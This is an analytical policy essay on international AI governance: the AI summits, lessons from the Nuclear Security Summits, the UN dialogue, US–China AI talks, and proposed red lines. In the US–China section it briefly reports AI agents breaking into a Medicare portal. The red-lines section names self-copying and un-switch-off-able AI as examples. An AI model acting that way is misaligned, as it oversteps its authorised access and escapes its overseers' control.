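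Hosts also prefer declarations because journalists can count the signatures on the last day of a summit. Nobody can tell whether a promise has been kept until a year or two later, when another government is in charge. India could present its text as a success because 89 countries backed it, while a demanding text backed by 15 would have looked like a failure. The shared risk thresholds lapsed between Seoul and Paris partly because the new host had other plans.

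### What the Nuclear Security Summits did differently

Non-binding summits can achieve more than this. In April 2010 President Barack Obama invited 46 other countries to Washington to discuss how to keep terrorists from getting material for a nuclear bomb. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Their joint communiqués were as cautious and non-binding as those of the AI summits. The difference was that many governments also brought promises of their own, which diplomats called "house gifts".

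A house gift was usually something one country could do by itself. Ukraine promised in 2010 to get rid of all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, by the next summit. The last of it left the country in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. Other countries promised to convert a research reactor to safer fuel, ratify a treaty or open a training centre. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint promises, known as "gift baskets", which other participants did not have to join.

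Governments reported on their progress at the later summits, and outsiders checked the reports. The Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American organisations, listed more than 60 promises that about 30 countries had made in 2010. By March 2012 they judged that the countries had kept about 80% of them.

That figure may overstate the summits' effect. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. Governments chose their own house gifts, and some promised things they had nearly finished. The United States had also been helping countries remove uranium, often at its own expense, for years before the summits. But a leader who had to face the same colleagues in two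 years had a strong reason to finish on time, and Ukraine's timing suggests that the deadline mattered.

The summits also helped bring a binding treaty amendment into force. In 2005, states agreed to amend the main convention on protecting nuclear material so that it would cover material stored or used at home, as well as material in international transport. Most of the ratifications the amendment needed came after the first summit, where leaders had urged one another to ratify. The United States did not ratify it until 2015. The amendment entered into force in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit.

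| | Nuclear Security Summits | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Four, 2010–2016 | Four since 2023, with a fifth due in 2027 |
| Countries | 47 to 53 attended | 28 endorsed the first main text, 89 the latest |
| Promises by single governments | Expected of participants | Occasional |
| National progress reports | From the second summit | No regular system |
| Who holds the dangerous thing | Mostly governments | Mostly companies |
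| How to check that a promise was kept | Weigh the uranium and watch it leave | Depends on tests that experts still dispute |

Some of what the summits achieved has lasted. The amendment still binds its parties, and the uranium has not gone back. In 2014, 35 countries signed a gift basket promising to follow international guidelines on nuclear security and to invite outside reviews. China and India joined later. Political attention weakened, however, and Russia boycotted the 2016 summit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that ranks countries' nuclear security, found that progress had slowed by 2020, and in 2023 it reported that security was getting worse in dozens of countries. The summits also left out military stocks, which contain more than 80% of the world's weapons-usable material.

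This method is harder to apply to AI. A government can ship its own uranium abroad, but it can't promise that a private company will keep a model safe unless it has a law to enforce the promise. It can still promise things within its own power. At Geneva, for example, Canada could promise to test every frontier model from a Canadian company before release by June 2028, and Kenya could promise to train 20 evaluators. Anyone could check at the next summit whether they had done it.

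### The United Nations

All 193 members of the United Nations belong to its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups took part. The sessions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

The Dialogue's great advantage is that no host can leave a country out, but it is only a forum for discussion. The General Assembly has authorised just one more session, in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, sent a low-level delegation, with a senior adviser from the White House science office speaking about adoption and economic growth. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN would produce much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated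 on a specific problem, such as incidents involving models whose weights anyone can download.

The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from all regions and a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. In its preliminary report, presented at the Dialogue, the panel warned that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. But the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's work. The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations either.

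A more ambitious idea is to create an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency. David Edelman, a former American official, heard it suggested at another UN conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called it a powerful idea but doubted that a single body could deal with all the concerns about AI. He argued that if national governments struggle to keep up with the technology, international organisations may struggle more. Edelman also pointed out that in UN language "intergovernmental" generally means that companies aren't invited. Excluding companies would be a bigger problem for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, which governments built.

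### Washington and Beijing

A deal between the United States and China would cover most of the world's frontier developers and need only two signatures. The two governments held only one official discussion of AI under President Joe Biden. Ryan Hass, who used to handle China policy at the White House, told Edelman that the meeting was "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of its agenda.

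President Donald Trump and Xi Jinping tried again in 2026, and met three times between May and November. After the first meeting, in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that China confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that China had given no date for it, and that the United States at first issued no similar statement.

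Officials held the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit soon afterwards. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he called for safeguards on AI while Trump resisted restrictions. On 26 September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the visit had produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

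The American and Chinese governments used different names for the talks. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had decided to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and it named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Chinese officials continued to call them the AI dialogue.

An incident channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's agents broke into the computers of a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's broke into the Medicare portal. Officials in Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could prevent them from retaliating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research group,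 examines the planned line and notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The channel would have two weak points. A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of, and OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach. The American government would therefore need companies to detect incidents quickly and report them, which no federal law generally requires. The other government also has to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

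On 10 November Bessent described plans for the next round, in Shenzhen. The two sides would share methods for testing AI and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would go further than anything the safety institutes have done with China.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent described the agreement the next day, saying humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would be broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) did not mention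 the incident line, the test methods or any agreement on military AI. On AI, it reported only that Xi wanted more communication about safety risks and wanted the technology to remain under human control.

Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, the promise is vague, because an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice is still "involved" in the decision. The two governments have also not published a text detailed enough for anyone to judge a breach.

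Experts disagree about how much the talks are worth. One contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counted the start of institution-building among the May summit's most profound achievements. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the working groups agreed in September could make relations more stable and less dependent on the two leaders (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). But the two countries still disagreed about American restrictions on AI chips when their leaders met in Shenzhen, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). They also distrusted each other's motives. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to talk about AI because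 it feared China was getting ahead.

Edelman and Hass have taken part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts for seven years. Edelman said those talks rest on mutual interest because there is no mutual trust. The same seems true of the official talks, which might therefore succeed where the two governments' interests overlap. Both want to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons, and neither would give the other an advantage by cooperating on this. Limits on AI training would be much harder to agree on.

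A deal between the United States and China would leave out other countries. Asked by a journalist in September whether the American–Chinese dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China thus supports the talks but would probably not want them to replace the wider forums, where it has more allies.

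### The G20

The G20 lies between these extremes. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and most leading AI companies are based in its member states. The United States chairs it in 2026, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at its leaders' summit in Miami in December.

G20 ministers issued a statement in September 2026, but it creates no legal duty. The group has no treaty, court or permanent secretariat, and it works by consensus. In 2019 its members adopted AI principles based on the OECD's, which the United States and China both accepted because they were general and voluntary. If governments used the G20 for safety, they would not need to build a new forum, and leaders already attend it every year. But those leaders also have to deal with trade, debt and wars, which would limit their attention to AI. The host also has considerable influence over the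 group. Trump announced in 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, a member.

### The call for red lines

The boldest alternative came from outside government. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual leaders' meeting, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its more than 200 prominent initial signatories included ten Nobel laureates, the computer scientists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris Call, was one of the organisers.

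The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to back the agreement with strong enforcement. They suggested examples without insisting on a particular list. Some are uses of AI, such as putting it in charge of nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern the systems themselves, such as an AI that copies itself without permission or one that humans can't switch off.

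Red lines have an advantage over general safety rules because governments can agree on what is intolerable while disagreeing about almost everything else. States banned biological weapons in 1972, in the middle of the Cold War, but the ban had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. A red line on AI behavior, such as a ban on models copying themselves, would also require a test for that ability, and governments would have to decide whether having the ability crosses the line or only using it.

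The American government rejected the approach two days after the launch, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had reached no such agreement. The reported understanding on military decisions comes closest, but it has no enforcement. Both co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel signed the call, but the panel makes no recommendations, so it can't press governments to adopt red lines.

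### Geneva 2027 and how to change the summits

The next chance to change the summit series is in Geneva in June 2027. By August 2026, the Swiss government had set out only broad outlines for the summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). It wants partnerships and joint approaches, not a treaty. Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister, told the UN Dialogue that AI governance must put people at the centre. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported that he wanted companies, researchers and civil society to have a real part in it. This would bring in the people who build and study the models, but the text would have to satisfy more participants.

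Critics of the recent summits have suggested, among other changes, giving safety a separate track with its own meeting and text, while the main summit continues to deal with access and development. Governments willing to promise something about severe risks could then do so without persuading all the others. The nuclear gift baskets worked this way, and China and India eventually joined one they had first declined. The Paris Call shows some demand for such a text.

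The drawback is that safety could become a side event that presidents and prime ministers skip. Countries without frontier companies might also object if the hosts reserved the track for a few invited states, as Britain did with its session on testing at Bletchley Park. The track should appeal most to those who thought Paris had abandoned safety. Those who welcomed the broader agenda have less reason to oppose it, as long as it doesn't take money or attention from that agenda. The United States is more likely to stay out than to stop others from joining.

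Another proposal is to begin each summit with reports on earlier promises, which would address RUSI's complaint about Paris and the frustration that ICT4Peace found. Part of a reporting system already exists. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies started in 2023, AI developers can answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The G7 updated the system in May 2026, but Brookings found that the texts from the G7 leaders' summit the next month didn't mention it.

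With reporting, governments and companies that expect to be questioned may promise less, just as legal penalties give companies a reason to soften their frameworks. But a modest promise that somebody checks is usually worth more than a grand, unchecked one. Companies that have broken their word, such as the six Seoul signatories without a framework, have the most to lose from this reform. They couldn't easily block it, because Switzerland doesn't need anybody's consent to put reports on the agenda and publish a list of who submitted one.

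The last proposal is to move the hardest questions to a small group of states that host frontier companies, such as the United States, China, Britain, France, Canada and South Korea. These states could bargain more quickly, and each could pass laws for its own developers. They could also discuss secrets that no government would share with 89 others, such as the results of tests for hacking ability.

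If a small group of countries set the rules, the rest of the world would have to live with them without having helped to make them. Guterres and Chinese officials already object to leaving developing countries out. The United States might prefer a small group to a UN body, but it has so far accepted only voluntary cooperation. Unless both the United States and China joined, the group would cover too few of the leading developers to achieve much. If they did join, it would depend on the same relationship as the talks that Trump and Xi began in May.

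The second of the three changes would be the easiest for Switzerland to make, but Switzerland would need help to make it last. Promises made in Geneva would be due at the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates, whose government will set the agenda. The hosts of the Nuclear Security Summits dealt with this problem by working together, and the American, South Korean and Dutch governments jointly led the 2014 gift basket. Before June 2027, the Swiss could ask the Emirati government to set aside time for the reports, then announce the answer in Geneva.
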